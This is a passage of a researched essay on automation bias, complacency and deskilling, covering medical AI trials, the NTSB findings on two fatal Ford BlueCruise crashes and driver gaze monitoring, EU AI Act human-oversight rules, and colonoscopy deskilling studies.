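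Physicians in a 2024 trial by Goh and colleagues may have done the same. The researchers gave 50 physicians complex written cases and let half of them use GPT-4, then a leading language model, alongside their usual resources. According to Sánchez, the median score was 76% for physicians with GPT-4 and 74% for those without it, a difference that chance could easily explain. GPT-4 working alone scored 92%. The researchers proposed that some physicians had dismissed correct suggestions that contradicted their first impression, or had asked the model poor questions, but they did not test these explanations.

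Some experiments find too much reliance and others too little. One likely reason is that participants saw the advice at different points in the task. Küper's dermatologists had to commit to an answer before they saw the advice, and people are often reluctant to abandon a judgement they have just made. Dratsch's radiologists could see a suggested rating as they worked, and Choudhury's participants only had to accept or reject a recommendation.

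Familiarity may matter as well. The dermatologists used an unfamiliar program for a single session and had been told it was wrong one time in five, but Bailey and Scerbo's participants monitored a highly reliable system less well as they got used to it. The same doctor could plausibly rely too little on a new program and too much on it two years later. No experiment described here followed doctors long enough to test this.

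Expertise also affects reliance. More experienced dermatologists in Küper's study relied less on the AI. Zewe's *The benefits of medical AI assistance vary based on user expertise* describes MIT research in which people without medical training deferred to a language model's wrong diagnoses, while clinicians more often recognised the mistakes. An expert has independent grounds for disagreeing with a machine. But expertise is only a partial defence, since even the very experienced radiologists in Dratsch's experiment got most cases wrong when the AI's suggestion was wrong.

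Sánchez proposes another explanation as an untested hypothesis. A radiologist can easily check a mark on a mammogram by looking at the marked spot, but checking a diagnosis written in fluent prose takes nearly as much work as reaching one independently. Doctors therefore can't easily tell whether written advice is good, and may accept bad advice or reject good advice.

Users can accept wrong outputs or reject correct ones, and general advice to trust the machine more, or less, will not fix both errors. In Küper's study, dermatologists who trusted the AI more were more likely to accept its correct advice, but also more likely to abandon their own correct answer when the AI was wrong. Choudhury's participants made both errors, accepting 50% of the wrong recommendations and rejecting 16% of the right ones. To reduce both, users need some way to tell which outputs are wrong.

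### When a better device does more harm

Simple arithmetic shows when growing reliance outweighs an improvement in the device. Let *f* be the chance that the device fails on a given use, and *m* the chance that the user misses the failure when it happens. The chance of harm per use is then:

harm rate = *f* × *m*

Suppose a manufacturer replaces a device that fails once in 1,000 uses with one that fails once in 5,000, and users respond by checking much less.

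| | Old device | New device |
|---|---|---|
| Device fails | 1 in 1,000 | 1 in 5,000 |
| User misses the failure | 10% | 60% |
| Harm rate | 1 in 10,000 | 1.2 in 10,000 |
| Failures in a million uses | 1,000 | 200 |
| Failures the users catch | 900 | 80 |
| Failures that do harm | 100 | 120 |

The new device is five times as reliable but does 20% more harm. The manufacturer's tests of the device alone would show only the improvement in reliability. Users would probably notice this improvement too, since they would catch 80 failures instead of 900.

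In general, a better device does more harm if the users' miss rate grows by a larger factor than the failure rate shrinks. With subscripts 1 for the old device and 2 for the new one, the condition is:

*m*₂ / *m*₁ > *f*₁ / *f*₂

In the example, the miss rate grows sixfold while the failure rate shrinks fivefold.

This effect is limited because users can't miss more than 100% of failures. If they missed 10% of the old device's failures, their miss rate can grow at most tenfold. Any new device that fails less than once in 10,000 uses will therefore do less harm than the old one, even if nobody checks it. If users were more careful and missed only 1% of the old device's failures, the new one would have to fail less than once in 100,000 uses to be safer unchecked.

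Parnas's warning about programs that "almost always work" therefore applies most strongly to devices in a middle range, where they are reliable enough that people stop checking them but still fail too often to be left unchecked. Where that range lies depends on how well people did the task before they had the device. In medicine and driving, an unaided person is often a fairer comparison than an older device.

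The formula treats all harm as equally serious and ignores cases in which the user overrides a device that was right. It also counts harm per use, but people may use a better device more often or in worse conditions. If the new device in the example were as safe per use as the old one but people used it twice as much, it would do twice as much harm in total.

### Why users and devices miss the same cases

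The *m* in the formula is the user's miss rate on the cases where the device fails. The miss rate on all cases is much easier to measure, but using it gives the right answer only if the device's failures are no harder for the user than other cases, which is often untrue.

Suppose 1,000 women with breast cancer attend screening. Of their cancers, 900 are easy to see and 100 are hard. The software misses 1% of the easy ones and 20% of the hard ones. A radiologist misses 2% of the easy ones and 50% of the hard ones. Assume for now that the software does not influence the radiologist.

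| Cancers | Software misses | Radiologist misses | Both miss |
|---|---|---|---|
| 900 easy | 9 | 18 | 0.2 |
| 100 hard | 20 | 50 | 10 |
| All 1,000 | 29 | 68 | 10.2 |

The software misses 2.9% of all the cancers and the radiologist misses 6.8%. In every 1,000 cancers, they miss about ten of the same ones, because their misses are concentrated among the same hard cancers. Multiplying their average miss rates predicts only two. The difference is the covariance, which measures how far the two miss rates rise and fall together from case to case. If the software had trouble mainly with cancers that the radiologist found easy, the covariance would be negative and the pair would do better than the averages predict.

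A device and its user are likely to struggle with the same cases, partly because they often work from the same information. Dense breast tissue can hide a tumour from both the software and the radiologist, and fog can hide a stopped car from both a camera and a driver. Developers also often train software on human judgements. The first Epic sepsis model learned from cases that clinicians had already recognised, so it was least useful for the patients they overlooked.

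A group at City University London studied these effects in an earlier generation of mammography software, which marked suspicious areas on the image. In *Effects of incorrect computer-aided detection (CAD) output on human decision-making in mammography* (2004), Alberdi, Povyakalo and colleagues had 20 readers examine 60 cases with the software's marks and a separate group of 19 examine the same cases without them. The researchers deliberately included many cancers that the software got wrong. The readers with the marks found fewer cancers, and the difference was largest for cancers the software had failed to mark correctly.

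In *How to Discriminate between Computer-Aided and Computer-Hindered Decisions* (2013), Povyakalo, Alberdi and colleagues then reanalysed an earlier trial in which 50 readers had interpreted 180 mammograms with and without the software. The trial had found no significant effect on average. The reanalysis sorted the cancers by how many readers missed them, and the readers by how well they could tell cancer from healthy tissue. The software had detected most of the 45 easier cancers, and the 44 less able readers found 1.6 percentage points more of these with its help. The six most able readers found 14.5 percentage points fewer of the 15 harder cancers when they used the software.

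The reanalysis was exploratory, and six readers are too few to settle much. But the pattern is worrying for a design that relies on experts as a safeguard. The best readers are the most likely to find a cancer that the software has missed, so their detection rate for those cancers can fall the furthest if the software makes them less thorough.

A user and a device can have different weaknesses, so the user may notice hazards that the device misses. This adds a lot of safety while the user is paying attention, but very little otherwise. In the San Antonio crash, the Ford's cruise control did not slow for a stopped Honda. A driver watching the road would have had a good chance of seeing the Honda, but the Ford's driver was distracted.

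### A trial in which readers with AI did well

The strongest evidence on the other side comes from the Mammography Screening with Artificial Intelligence (MASAI) trial in Sweden's national screening programme. It randomly assigned 105,934 women either to standard screening, in which two radiologists read each mammogram, or to screening with AI. In the AI group, software scored every mammogram for risk and marked suspicious areas on the higher-risk images. One radiologist read the mammograms with lower scores, and two read those with the highest.

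Sánchez presents the results from the trial's three published analyses. An interval cancer is one detected between screening rounds, after the screening found nothing.

| | With AI | Standard double reading |
|---|---|---|
| Cancers found at screening, per 1,000 women | 6.4 | 5.0 |
| Interval cancers, per 1,000 women | 1.55 | 1.76 |
| Share of cancers found at screening (sensitivity) | 80.5% | 73.8% |
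| Share of women without cancer correctly cleared (specificity) | 98.5% | 98.5% |

The radiologists also had 44% less reading to do. The interval cancers matter most here because they include the cancers that both the software and the radiologists missed. If complacency had made radiologists working with the software less safe, the AI group should have had more interval cancers, but it had slightly fewer. That difference could be due to chance, but the final analysis, published in 2026, established that AI-supported reading was not meaningfully worse than standard reading by this measure.

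The trial is compatible with the experiments in which AI made readers miss more cancers, because AI can help readers with the cancers it flags and hinder them with the ones it misses. The overall result depends on how many there are of each. Suppose readers' detection rate falls by 32 percentage points on the cancers the AI misses, as the median did in the eye-tracking study. If the AI misses 10% of cancers, readers still detect more overall as long as they gain more than 3.6 points on the other 90%. If it misses 30%, they need to gain almost 14 points on the rest. Experimenters studying automation bias include many AI errors in their test sets, which makes a net loss much more likely than in ordinary screening.

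The way MASAI used the software may also have helped. Radiologists could quickly check the areas it marked, and two readers still examined each of the mammograms most likely to show cancer. This directed human attention to where it was most useful, rather than requiring people to watch for a failure that almost never happens.

Some of the extra detection may be worth less than it appears. Screening found 1.4 more cancers per 1,000 women in the AI group, but that group had only 0.2 fewer interval cancers per 1,000. Many of the additional cancers might have been found at the next screening round, and some might never have caused harm. Finding harmless cancers raises the sensitivity figure without helping anyone. The trial did not measure this overdiagnosis or deaths from breast cancer.

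The trial's totals also don't show how well readers detected the cancers that the software scored low, and gains on other cancers could hide a loss there. The radiologists had learned to read mammograms without the software, so the totals don't show how well people who train with it from the start would catch its mistakes.

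## Keeping a human supervisor attentive

A Level 2 car needs a driver who watches the road, and drivers tend to stop watching once the car has driven well for long enough. Some carmakers have responded by installing a camera that checks where the driver is looking. In early 2024, two Fords with such cameras hit stopped vehicles within eight days of each other, and three people died. Both cars had recorded where their drivers were looking in the last seconds before the crash, so investigators could examine how both the supervision and the automation failed.

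### What the car does and what the driver must do

Both cars were 2022 Mustang Mach-Es running BlueCruise, Ford's partial-automation system. BlueCruise combines adaptive cruise control, which holds the driver's chosen speed and slows behind slower traffic, with steering that keeps the car in the middle of its lane. The driver has to catch whatever the system misses and can't count on a warning, because the car can't warn about a hazard it hasn't detected.

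In BlueCruise's hands-required mode, the car checks the driver's gaze and whether the driver is applying force to the steering wheel. This mode works on most roads with clear lane markings, at up to 113 miles an hour. The hands-free mode works only on certain mapped highways, at up to 80 miles an hour, and checks gaze alone. Both crashes happened in hands-free mode.

Ford's camera improved on earlier systems that measured only the force on the steering wheel. The NTSB had seen the weakness of that method in a 2016 crash near Williston, Florida, the first fatal partial-automation crash it investigated. Tesla's Autopilot was on for 37 minutes of that trip and detected force from the driver's hands for a total of 25 seconds.

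### How a camera turns gaze into alerts

The camera sits on top of the steering column and films the driver's face. Software estimates where the head and eyes are pointing and assigns the gaze to a zone. Only a gaze at the windshield counts as attentive. The other zones include the instrument display, the centre screen, the side windows and the footwells. The estimate can be off by up to 4.1 degrees, or about two and a half inches at the bottom of the windshield.

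A timer runs while the driver's gaze is outside the windshield zone. After five seconds, the car shows a visual warning and sounds a chime. If the driver is looking at the instrument display, the first warning is only visual, and the chime follows three seconds later. If the driver still does not look up, the car gives a continuous sound and an alert the driver can feel. Finally, the car brakes to about 6 miles an hour, or to a complete stop if it cannot detect the lane lines.

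All of this depends on where the driver is looking, which is only a rough guide to what they are thinking about. Ford did not design the camera system to detect drowsiness or drunkenness.

### San Antonio: a glance that reset the timer

The driver who hit the stopped Honda in San Antonio on 24 February was following directions on his car's centre screen to a charging station. He had bought the car new and it had covered more than 11,000 miles, so inexperience does not explain what happened. The road was straight and lit, with a clear view of the Honda for 1,300 feet, or about 12 seconds at his speed. A woman driving a Chevrolet ahead of him had seen the Honda and changed lanes, by her estimate 5 to 15 seconds before the crash.

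The Ford had alerted its driver twice for looking away, 29 seconds and 8 seconds before the impact. The NTSB report lists his glances over the last five seconds. The distances in the table assume a constant speed of 74.7 miles an hour.

| Seconds before impact | Driver looked at | Duration | Distance travelled |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5.0 to 3.6 | Screen | 1.4 seconds | 153 feet |
| 3.6 to 3.2 | Road | 0.4 seconds | 44 feet |
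| 3.2 to 1.6 | Screen | 1.6 seconds | 175 feet |
| 1.6 to 1.2 | Road | 0.4 seconds | 44 feet |
| 1.2 to 0.2 | Screen | 1.0 second | 110 feet |
| 0.2 to 0 | Road | 0.2 seconds | 22 feet |

He looked at the road for one second out of five and never braked or steered. He told the police, "I saw a black thing, and that's about all."

The software still classified him as attentive throughout, with medium to high confidence. Any look at the road of at least 0.2 seconds reset the five-second timer, so the timer never ran out. A driver could look away for 4.8 seconds, look up for 0.2, and repeat this for a whole journey without an alert. That driver would look away 96% of the time, and at 75 miles an hour the car would cover about 530 feet between glances.

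Each of the three looks at the screen was also shorter than two seconds, the maximum that NHTSA recommends in its guidelines for in-car screens, but even shorter glances can be dangerous. In a simulator experiment by Horrey and Wickens (2007), which the NTSB cites, a hazard appeared about 2.5 seconds ahead just after drivers looked back at the road. Drivers who had looked away for less than 1.1 seconds took an average of 1.5 seconds to respond and had no collisions. Those who had looked away for more than 1.6 seconds took an average of 2 seconds and sometimes crashed. All the drivers were driving manually, so the experiment did not measure any extra delay from relying on automation.

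### Philadelphia: a phone in the line of sight

At 3:16 a.m. on 3 March, the second Ford was travelling at about 72 miles an hour through a work zone on Interstate 95 in Philadelphia, where the limit was 45. A Toyota Prius had broken down in the left lane, and the driver of a Hyundai Elantra had stopped behind it to help. A Hyundai Genesis ahead of the Ford swerved around them, lost control and hit the barriers. The Ford stayed in its lane and struck the Elantra without any braking or steering by the driver or the car. The drivers of the Elantra and the Prius both died.

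The Genesis may have hidden the stopped cars from the Ford's driver until it swerved. Investigators could not tell how long it had blocked her view, because the Ford's main automation recorder kept only two seconds of data from before the impact, and by then the Genesis was already moving out of the way. With a clear view, she could have seen the Elantra for about 5 seconds at her speed, or nearly 8 seconds at the speed limit. The NTSB concluded that an attentive driver at the speed limit would probably have had time to start avoiding it.

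Twenty-six seconds before the crash, she had received an alert for looking away. But the software classified her, with high confidence, as looking at the road throughout the last five seconds. The camera's one saved photograph, from two seconds before the impact, shows her sitting upright with her eyes open and her left hand around a dark rectangular object that investigators believe was probably a phone. Her phone records show no call or text at that moment, but they would not show whether she was using an app.

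The investigators tested whether the system would have missed a phone by putting a man in the same position in a parked Mach-E and watching the software's output. When he looked at a phone held upright or sideways above the steering wheel, the software classified his gaze as on the windshield. When he looked at the top of the wheel with no phone there, it correctly classified his gaze as off the road. The camera faces the driver from the steering column, so it cannot detect an object that blocks the view between the wheel and the windshield. The test shows that she could have used a phone without triggering an alert, but it does not establish whether she did.

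A software change could fix the San Antonio flaw, because the camera had measured the driver's glances well enough and only the rule for counting them was too lenient. The Philadelphia flaw is harder to fix because the driver's eyes were pointing towards the road. The system would need other evidence, such as the position of her hands, to detect the phone.

### Why emergency braking did not make up for it

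Both Fords were travelling too fast for their cruise control to slow for a stopped car, which left only the emergency brake. It needed the highest of six confidence levels, from 0 to 5, and the Philadelphia recording shows how far short of that the system fell:

- At 2.0 and 1.8 seconds before the impact, the system detected a moving vehicle ahead and to the right, which was probably the Genesis.
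- From 1.6 to 0.6 seconds before, it detected no vehicle in the Ford's path.
- At 0.4 seconds before, it detected a stationary vehicle 49 feet ahead, with a confidence of 0.
- In the last 0.2 seconds, it requested a collision warning, too late for anyone to act on.

The NTSB thinks the late detection probably came from radar alone, since the camera had detected no threat. Manufacturers are reluctant to let radar alone trigger hard braking because of the risk of false alarms. In San Antonio, the equivalent recorder saved no data from the crash, and investigators could not establish why.

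The Mach-E had done well in safety tests, but none of them covered a crash like these. The American government's rating programme tested emergency braking towards a stopped car at no more than 25 miles an hour, and its European counterpart at no more than about 50. A new American standard will require cars to avoid hitting a stopped vehicle at up to 62 miles an hour, and to start braking at up to 90, including at night. Most new vehicles must comply from September 2029.

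Braking too late to avoid a crash could still save lives. The NTSB calculated that if a car going 74 miles an hour braked hard at the distance a car going 62 needs to stop, it would hit at about 39. In a study of American crash data, the risk of serious or fatal injury in a rear-end collision was about 76% at 74 miles an hour and less than 1% at 39.

Stationary vehicles were also a shared weakness of the drivers and the sensors. At high speed and at night, the sensors had difficulty with them, and drivers do not expect to meet one on a quiet highway at night.

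### Other causes, recommendations and replies

Alcohol played a part in both crashes. The NTSB estimated that the Philadelphia driver had a blood alcohol level of 0.14 to 0.19 grams per decilitre, about twice the legal limit of 0.08, and she had also used cannabis. In San Antonio, police found no sign that the Ford's driver was drunk, but the Honda's driver probably had a level above 0.3, which may be why he had stopped in the middle of a highway.

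Speed also mattered in Philadelphia. Ford sells a feature that adjusts the cruising speed to the posted limit, but BlueCruise works without it, and drivers can set the feature to allow up to 20 miles an hour over. The Philadelphia driver was drunk, speeding and probably using her phone, so nobody can say how much the automation contributed. San Antonio is a clearer case of overreliance, because the driver was sober and only about 5 miles an hour over the limit.

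In letters dated 14 April 2026, the NTSB (2026) asked Ford to make its monitoring count repeated short glances, distinguish a look at the road from a look at a phone, and time its alerts to minimize how long drivers look away from the road. It also asked Ford to keep emergency braking on whenever BlueCruise is running. Drivers could switch it off, although neither of these two drivers had. The NTSB urged NHTSA to require similar monitoring in all new Level 2 cars, and the Department of Transportation to issue guidelines that include maximum speeds. It requested replies within 90 days but cannot force anyone to act.

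Ford said it would seriously consider the recommendations. According to ArcaMax, a spokesperson also said that the investigation "found no quality defects or equipment failures in BlueCruise" and that alcohol was a key factor in the crashes. The lack of defects is compatible with the investigators' criticism, which was mostly about how Ford had designed the system. The claim about alcohol fits the Philadelphia crash much better than the San Antonio one. In the reporter David Shepardson's account, Ford noted more precisely that one of the two Mach-E drivers was impaired.

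CBT News reported that NHTSA said it would review the recommendations and had three investigations into BlueCruise pending. NHTSA began a preliminary evaluation in April 2024 and later moved to a more detailed engineering analysis. When it opened that analysis, the agency knew of four crashes, two of them fatal.

### Why the crash record is hard to read

Neither two crashes nor the national figures can show how often supervision fails. NHTSA requires manufacturers to report serious crashes in which a Level 2 system was in use within 30 seconds before the crash, but they can only report crashes they know about. Ford learned of the San Antonio crash two weeks after it happened, when the driver posted about it on an owners' forum, and of the Philadelphia crash after a month, when the NTSB contacted the company.

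Between July 2021 and December 2025 Ford reported 35 crashes and Tesla reported 2,439, about 85% of the national total. These counts are a poor measure of relative danger, partly because the companies learn of crashes differently. Tesla learned of 83% of its reported crashes from data its cars sent automatically, while Ford's data programmes did not transmit whether an airbag had gone off. The NTSB concluded that manufacturers as a whole probably underreport crashes. Calculating a crash rate also requires the number of miles driven with automation on. The NTSB had wanted manufacturers to report this since 2017, but NHTSA never required it.

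Even an accurately reported crash may be weak evidence about the automation. In *NTSB investigators confirm Tesla driver overrode Full Self-Driving system in fatal crash* (July 2026), Campbell described a crash in which the driver had overridden Tesla's most advanced driver-assistance system. Drivers can typically override such systems by steering or pressing a pedal, so a crash can count as involving automation even though the driver had taken over some of the control. Such a crash may still raise questions about the design, for example if the driver misunderstood what the car was doing. NHTSA was also investigating the crash Campbell described.

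Add-on devices further complicate the record. TechRadar's *Comma’s self-driving car kit faces federal probe* (September 2026) reports that NHTSA is investigating a kit that owners can fit to more than 350 car models from 27 manufacturers. More than 30,000 vehicles have one. The agency knew of five crashes. Two reportedly killed three people in total, and in some of the five the car hit a stopped or slow vehicle in its own lane. The carmaker did not design the kit and may not know that it was steering.

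### Can better monitoring make supervision work?

Some people think supervision can work if the monitoring is good enough. They can point to Euro NCAP, the European car-safety rating programme, which already requires cars to meet stricter rules for its top ratings.

| | The Fords that crashed | Euro NCAP's criteria |
|---|---|---|
| One long look away | Alert after 5 seconds | Alert after 3 seconds |
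| Repeated short looks away | Not counted | Counted, up to 10 seconds in any 30 |
| Look at the road that resets the count | 0.2 seconds | 2 seconds |
| Phone held near the top of the wheel | Counted as looking at the road | The system must detect it |

The San Antonio driver's last alert came 8 seconds before the impact, after he had looked away for either 5 or 8 seconds. Under the three-second limit in these rules, it would have come 10 to 13 seconds before the impact, and his brief glances at the road afterwards would not have reset anything. The NTSB estimates that he looked away for 14 to 20 of the last 30 seconds, well over the limit of 10, so he would probably have had another alert.

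But the alert he did receive came early enough. Eight seconds before the impact, the Ford was nearly 900 feet from the Honda and the view was clear. If he had looked up and kept looking, he would have had time to stop or change lanes. The alert apparently brought his eyes back to the road, but within a few seconds he was studying the screen again. A stricter system might interrupt such a driver more often without changing what he does between alerts.

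The opposing view is that people cannot keep supervising a system that almost never needs them. The experiments on complacency support this view, as does research on what people notice while looking. Kosovicheva and colleagues (2022) showed people brief clips of road scenes. When only 1% of the clips contained a hazard, viewers missed sudden, obvious hazards 57% of the time. In an earlier experiment, where half the clips contained a hazard, people could detect most of them in less than half a second. Drivers may therefore miss a hazard even when a gaze camera keeps them facing the road, because they do not expect something they have not met in thousands of miles.

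Drivers may also notice a hazard and wait for the car to deal with it. Victor and colleagues (2018) found that some drivers crashed because they expected the automation to respond, even though they were looking at the obstacle and had their hands on the wheel. Every monitoring system in use would have classified these drivers as attentive.

Evidence from ordinary driving suggests that people adapt to the alerts. In a 2025 study by Mueller and colleagues, drivers using a hands-required system got a hands-off-wheel warning every 3.2 miles on average. They presumably put their hands back after each warning, but they kept taking them off again.

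The Insurance Institute for Highway Safety, a research group funded by American insurers, compared the crash rates of cars that had partial automation with those of similar cars that had only crash-avoidance features such as emergency braking. Partial automation did not lower the crash rate. This is weak evidence against both a large safety benefit and a large increase in crashes, and it comes from Nissan and BMW models no newer than 2019.

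Designers can also give the driver something to do. Some hands-required systems keep to the lane a little less precisely and let the driver steer along with the car. Fuchs and colleagues (2024) report that drivers notice this imprecision and stay more engaged. The NTSB considers this kind of design more effective than warnings, but it doesn't work in hands-free systems, whose main attraction is that drivers can take their hands off the wheel.

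Better monitoring is worth having because it can cut short the longest lapses in attention and requires only modest changes. But it can't make the driver a dependable backup, since no camera measures whether someone would recognise a rare hazard and act in time. Manufacturers should therefore not rely on the driver to handle hazards they know the car will miss. Ford, for example, could have limited hands-free driving to the speeds at which its cruise control responds to stopped cars, which could have helped even an inattentive driver. Driverless cars avoid the supervision problem, but their software has to handle every such hazard itself.

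### What European law asks of human overseers

Article 14 of the European Union's AI Act, adopted in 2024, requires human oversight of AI systems that the Act classes as high-risk. These include many medical devices and software for tasks such as screening job applicants. Providers must design the system so that people can oversee it effectively while it is in use. Overseers must be able to understand its limits, notice when it behaves abnormally, interpret its output correctly, disregard or reverse that output, and stop the system. The oversight measures must suit the system's risks, its autonomy and the setting in which it is used.

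The article also requires providers to enable overseers to remain aware of automation bias, meaning that they may rely on the output too readily, especially when the system gives advice for a human decision. For systems that identify people remotely, for instance by their faces in camera footage, at least two competent people must separately confirm a match before anyone acts on it, with some exceptions.

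Under the 2024 text, the duty was to start on 2 August 2026 for uses such as recruitment, and on 2 August 2027 for AI in products such as medical devices. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed postponing these dates, to December 2027 and August 2028 at the latest, so the duty may start later than originally planned.

As adopted, the Act does not apply Article 14 directly to cars, which have their own, more specific safety legislation. Since July 2026, that legislation has required all new cars in the European Union to have a system that monitors the driver's gaze and warns of distraction, in both manual driving and partial automation.

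Article 14 is vaguer about what counts as success, and does not say how many of a system's errors an overseer must catch. Making people aware of automation bias is unlikely to achieve much alone, because Parasuraman and Manzey's review found that training and instructions do not prevent it. A hospital could train its staff and give them a stop button without knowing what share of the system's errors they catch. To find out, it would have to insert known errors into the system's output, under safe conditions, and count how many the staff notice.

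## When users can no longer manage without the device

Article 14 requires that overseers be able to stop a high-risk AI system, but stopping it helps only if somebody can then do the work without it. Even people who notice a failure at once may be unable to take over. Parnas's warning applies here too, because people who depend on a device may no longer have the skill, staff or equipment to manage without it.

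### Bainbridge's ironies

In *Ironies of Automation* (1983), the psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge explained how operators lose their skills when industrial plants and aircraft are automated. Designers automate the tasks they know how to automate and leave the rest to a human operator, who has to watch for failures and take over when one occurs. But the operator used to stay in practice by doing the routine work that the machine now does.

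An experienced operator can move a process smoothly to a new level with few adjustments, while an inexperienced one overshoots, corrects too far and overshoots again. Physical skills fade without use, so a formerly experienced operator who has only been monitoring may now perform like a beginner. He may also struggle to tell whether a swing in the output comes from a fault in the plant or from his own clumsy control. He usually has to take over because something has gone wrong, and the job then demands more skill than usual.

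People also find it harder to recall knowledge they rarely use, and they learn how a plant behaves mainly by controlling it and seeing the result. Bainbridge reported a concern that the automated plants of her time relied on skills their operators had learned before automation, which later generations of operators would not have.

Even a well-practised operator lacks current knowledge of the process when taking over. Operators of manual plants would arrive 15 to 30 minutes before their shift to get a feel for what the process was doing. An operator who must take over within seconds has no time for this.

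Bainbridge concluded that the most successful automated systems, which rarely need human help, may need the greatest investment in operator training. Her argument explains why operators' skills can be expected to decline, but not how fast or how far they decline in a particular job.

### Skill, organisation and equipment

An organisation can lose the ability to work without a device even if practice keeps every employee skilled. Suppose a hospital uses software to read most of its scans and employs half as many radiologists as before. If the software fails, those radiologists may still read each scan well but be too few to keep up.

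The hospital may also have got rid of the equipment it would need to manage without the device. Bainbridge worried about operators who are used to computer-generated displays and lose them in an emergency. She thought it sensible to wire the displays for the most important information directly to the instruments, so that these displays would still work without the computer.

| Loss | Example | Remedy |
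|---|---|---|
| A person's skill | A doctor overlooks more growths without the software | Regular practice without the device |
| An organisation's staff and procedures | Too few people can answer calls for help | Reserve staff, plans and drills |
| The physical means of working by hand | A ward has no paper forms | Backup equipment that staff keep and test |

### The Polish colonoscopy study

Colonoscopy offers a way to measure the loss of individual skill. A doctor passes a camera through the patient's large bowel to look for polyps, including adenomas, which can turn into cancer. The adenoma detection rate is the share of examinations in which the doctor finds at least one adenoma, and doctors with higher rates prevent more cancer. AI software can help by marking suspected polyps on the screen during the examination.

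Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues (2025), in *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy*, studied four Polish clinics that introduced such software in late 2021. The clinics were in a trial that used the software on some days and not on others. The researchers compared examinations done without AI in the three months before the software arrived with those done without it in the three months after. They left out the first 100 examinations at each clinic after the software arrived, to give the doctors time to get used to it.

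The 19 doctors averaged 27.6 years' experience, and each had performed more than 2,000 colonoscopies. The main comparison covered 1,443 examinations without AI. The table also includes the examinations with AI, which the researchers analysed separately.

| | Examinations | Adenoma found | Detection rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before AI arrived | 795 | 226 | 28.4% |
| After it arrived, AI off | 648 | 145 | 22.4% |
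| After it arrived, AI on | 734 | 186 | 25.3% |

In examinations done without AI, the adenoma detection rate fell by 6.0 percentage points after the software arrived (95% confidence interval 1.6 to 10.5). The researchers adjusted for age, sex and other differences between the patients, and found that the odds of detecting an adenoma (the chance of finding one divided by the chance of not finding one) were 31% lower than before (odds ratio 0.69, confidence interval 0.53 to 0.89).

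The number of advanced adenomas found, which are closer to becoming cancer, hardly changed. The doctors found cancer in six patients before they had the software and in eight afterwards, on days when they worked without it. Both kinds of growth were too rare to rule out a decline in detection, but the study gives no sign that doctors missed more of them.

### Other explanations for the fall

The study had no comparison group of clinics that never used AI, so something else that changed that winter could have caused the fall. On 1 January 2022, Poland suspended its colonoscopy screening programme. The clinics used the freed capacity to see more patients from their waiting lists, and the number of examinations in the study rose from 795 to 1,382. Busier doctors may have inspected each bowel less thoroughly, but the researchers had no data on how long the inspections took.

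The mix of patients changed too. Those on AI-off days were slightly younger, which would lower the detection rate, but more of them were men, which would raise it. The adjustment accounts for both differences, but it can't fully account for differences in why patients came, because the reason was unknown for more than a third of them.

The results of the examinations with AI are also hard to explain by deskilling. If the software helps and nothing else has changed, doctors using it should find adenomas more often than they did before it was introduced. Their rate was 25.3%, lower than the original 28.4%, though chance could explain the difference. A change in patients or workload would lower the rate both with and without AI. Deskilling could produce the same pattern, but only if it lowered detection by more than the software raised it.

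Such experienced doctors are also unlikely to have forgotten how to find polyps within three months, especially as they were still doing nearly half their examinations without AI. Budzyń and colleagues suggest that doctors who come to rely on the software may be less motivated and focused when it is off. That would be more a change in attention than a loss of skill, and it might reverse quickly.

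van de Sande, Sleijfer and colleagues (2025), in a letter published under the same title as the study, argue that doctors may redirect their effort when a tool reliably does part of the job. A doctor who expects the software to spot polyps might concentrate on exposing hidden parts of the bowel. They consider this harmful only if the institution fails to preserve the abilities it needs when the software is absent or wrong. In their reply to the letters, Budzyń, Romańczyk and Mori described their study as hypothesis-generating and called for rigorous trials.

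### Later studies of colonoscopy

A Norwegian trial found no lasting loss of skill. In *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists*, Pedersen, Mori and colleagues (2026) followed 13 doctors through 5,013 examinations before, during and after a period with AI, and counted those in which the doctor found at least one polyp of 5 millimetres or more.

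| Doctors | Before AI | With AI | After its removal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Six experienced | 28.3% | 26.7% | 27.2% |
| Seven less experienced | 31.9% | 39.5% | 36.3% |

The less experienced doctors found more polyps with AI. After adjustment for differences between patients, neither group did significantly better or worse after the AI was removed than before it was introduced. Pedersen and colleagues point out that they tested doctors after the AI had gone, while the Polish doctors were still alternating between days with and without it. Both results could be right if the loss is temporary.

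However, the Norwegian trial does not rule out a real decline. The confidence interval for the experienced doctors includes a fall of about five percentage points, nearly as large as the fall found in Poland. These doctors also gained nothing measurable from the AI, so they may never have relied on it much.

*Long-term impact of computer-aided adenoma detection* (Okumura, Kudo and colleagues, 2025) studied a Japanese hospital that installed AI in half its examination rooms. Adenoma detection in the rooms without AI did not decline over three years. The editorial *Long-term learning and not deskilling* (2025) called this reassuring but noted that the study covered a single hospital and that the research team included developers of the software.

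A letter about the Japanese study, *Artificial intelligence-supported polyp detection (CADe) at colonoscopy* (2026), suggests that AI may distract doctors with trivial growths. Doctors found larger adenomas more often without AI, and invasive cancer more than twice as often. But if the two groups had equal rates of cancer, the doctors using AI must have missed more than half of the cancers. It seems at least as likely that the groups differed in some undetected way.

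These studies give weak evidence of a temporary decline and none of a permanent one. They also provide little evidence about doctors who learn with AI from the start. Even the less experienced Norwegians had performed at least 100 colonoscopies before the trial. *AI lifts adenoma detection across all skill levels* (Calafiore, 2026) reports that an editorial on a large American study warned that AI could become a crutch for trainees and hide their lack of skill until the AI was removed.

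A device can still be a good choice even if its users lose some of their unaided skill. In that American study, the detection rate rose by 4.2 points at hospitals that received AI and fell by 0.7 at the others, which suggests a benefit of about 5 points. If doctors gain 5 points when the AI is on and lose 6 when it is off, they will find more adenomas overall as long as it is off for less than 45% of examinations. This comparison works for colonoscopy because missing one more adenoma does limited harm on average, but it would be a poor guide for an aircraft, where a single failed takeover can kill everyone on board.

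### The San Francisco power cut

On 20 December 2025, a fire at an electrical substation cut power to nearly a third of San Francisco and turned off many of its traffic lights. Waymo had designed its driverless taxis to treat a dark traffic light as a four-way stop, where vehicles take turns. Sometimes a car also sent a request to a remote assistant to confirm that it could proceed.

Waymo's cars crossed more than 7,000 dark intersections that day. But Waymo's *Autonomously navigating the real world* (2025) explains that the outage caused a spike in confirmation requests, which led to a backlog. Cars stopped to wait for answers, sometimes in the middle of congested streets. Waymo had introduced these confirmations as a precaution when its service was smaller, and they had worked in smaller outages.

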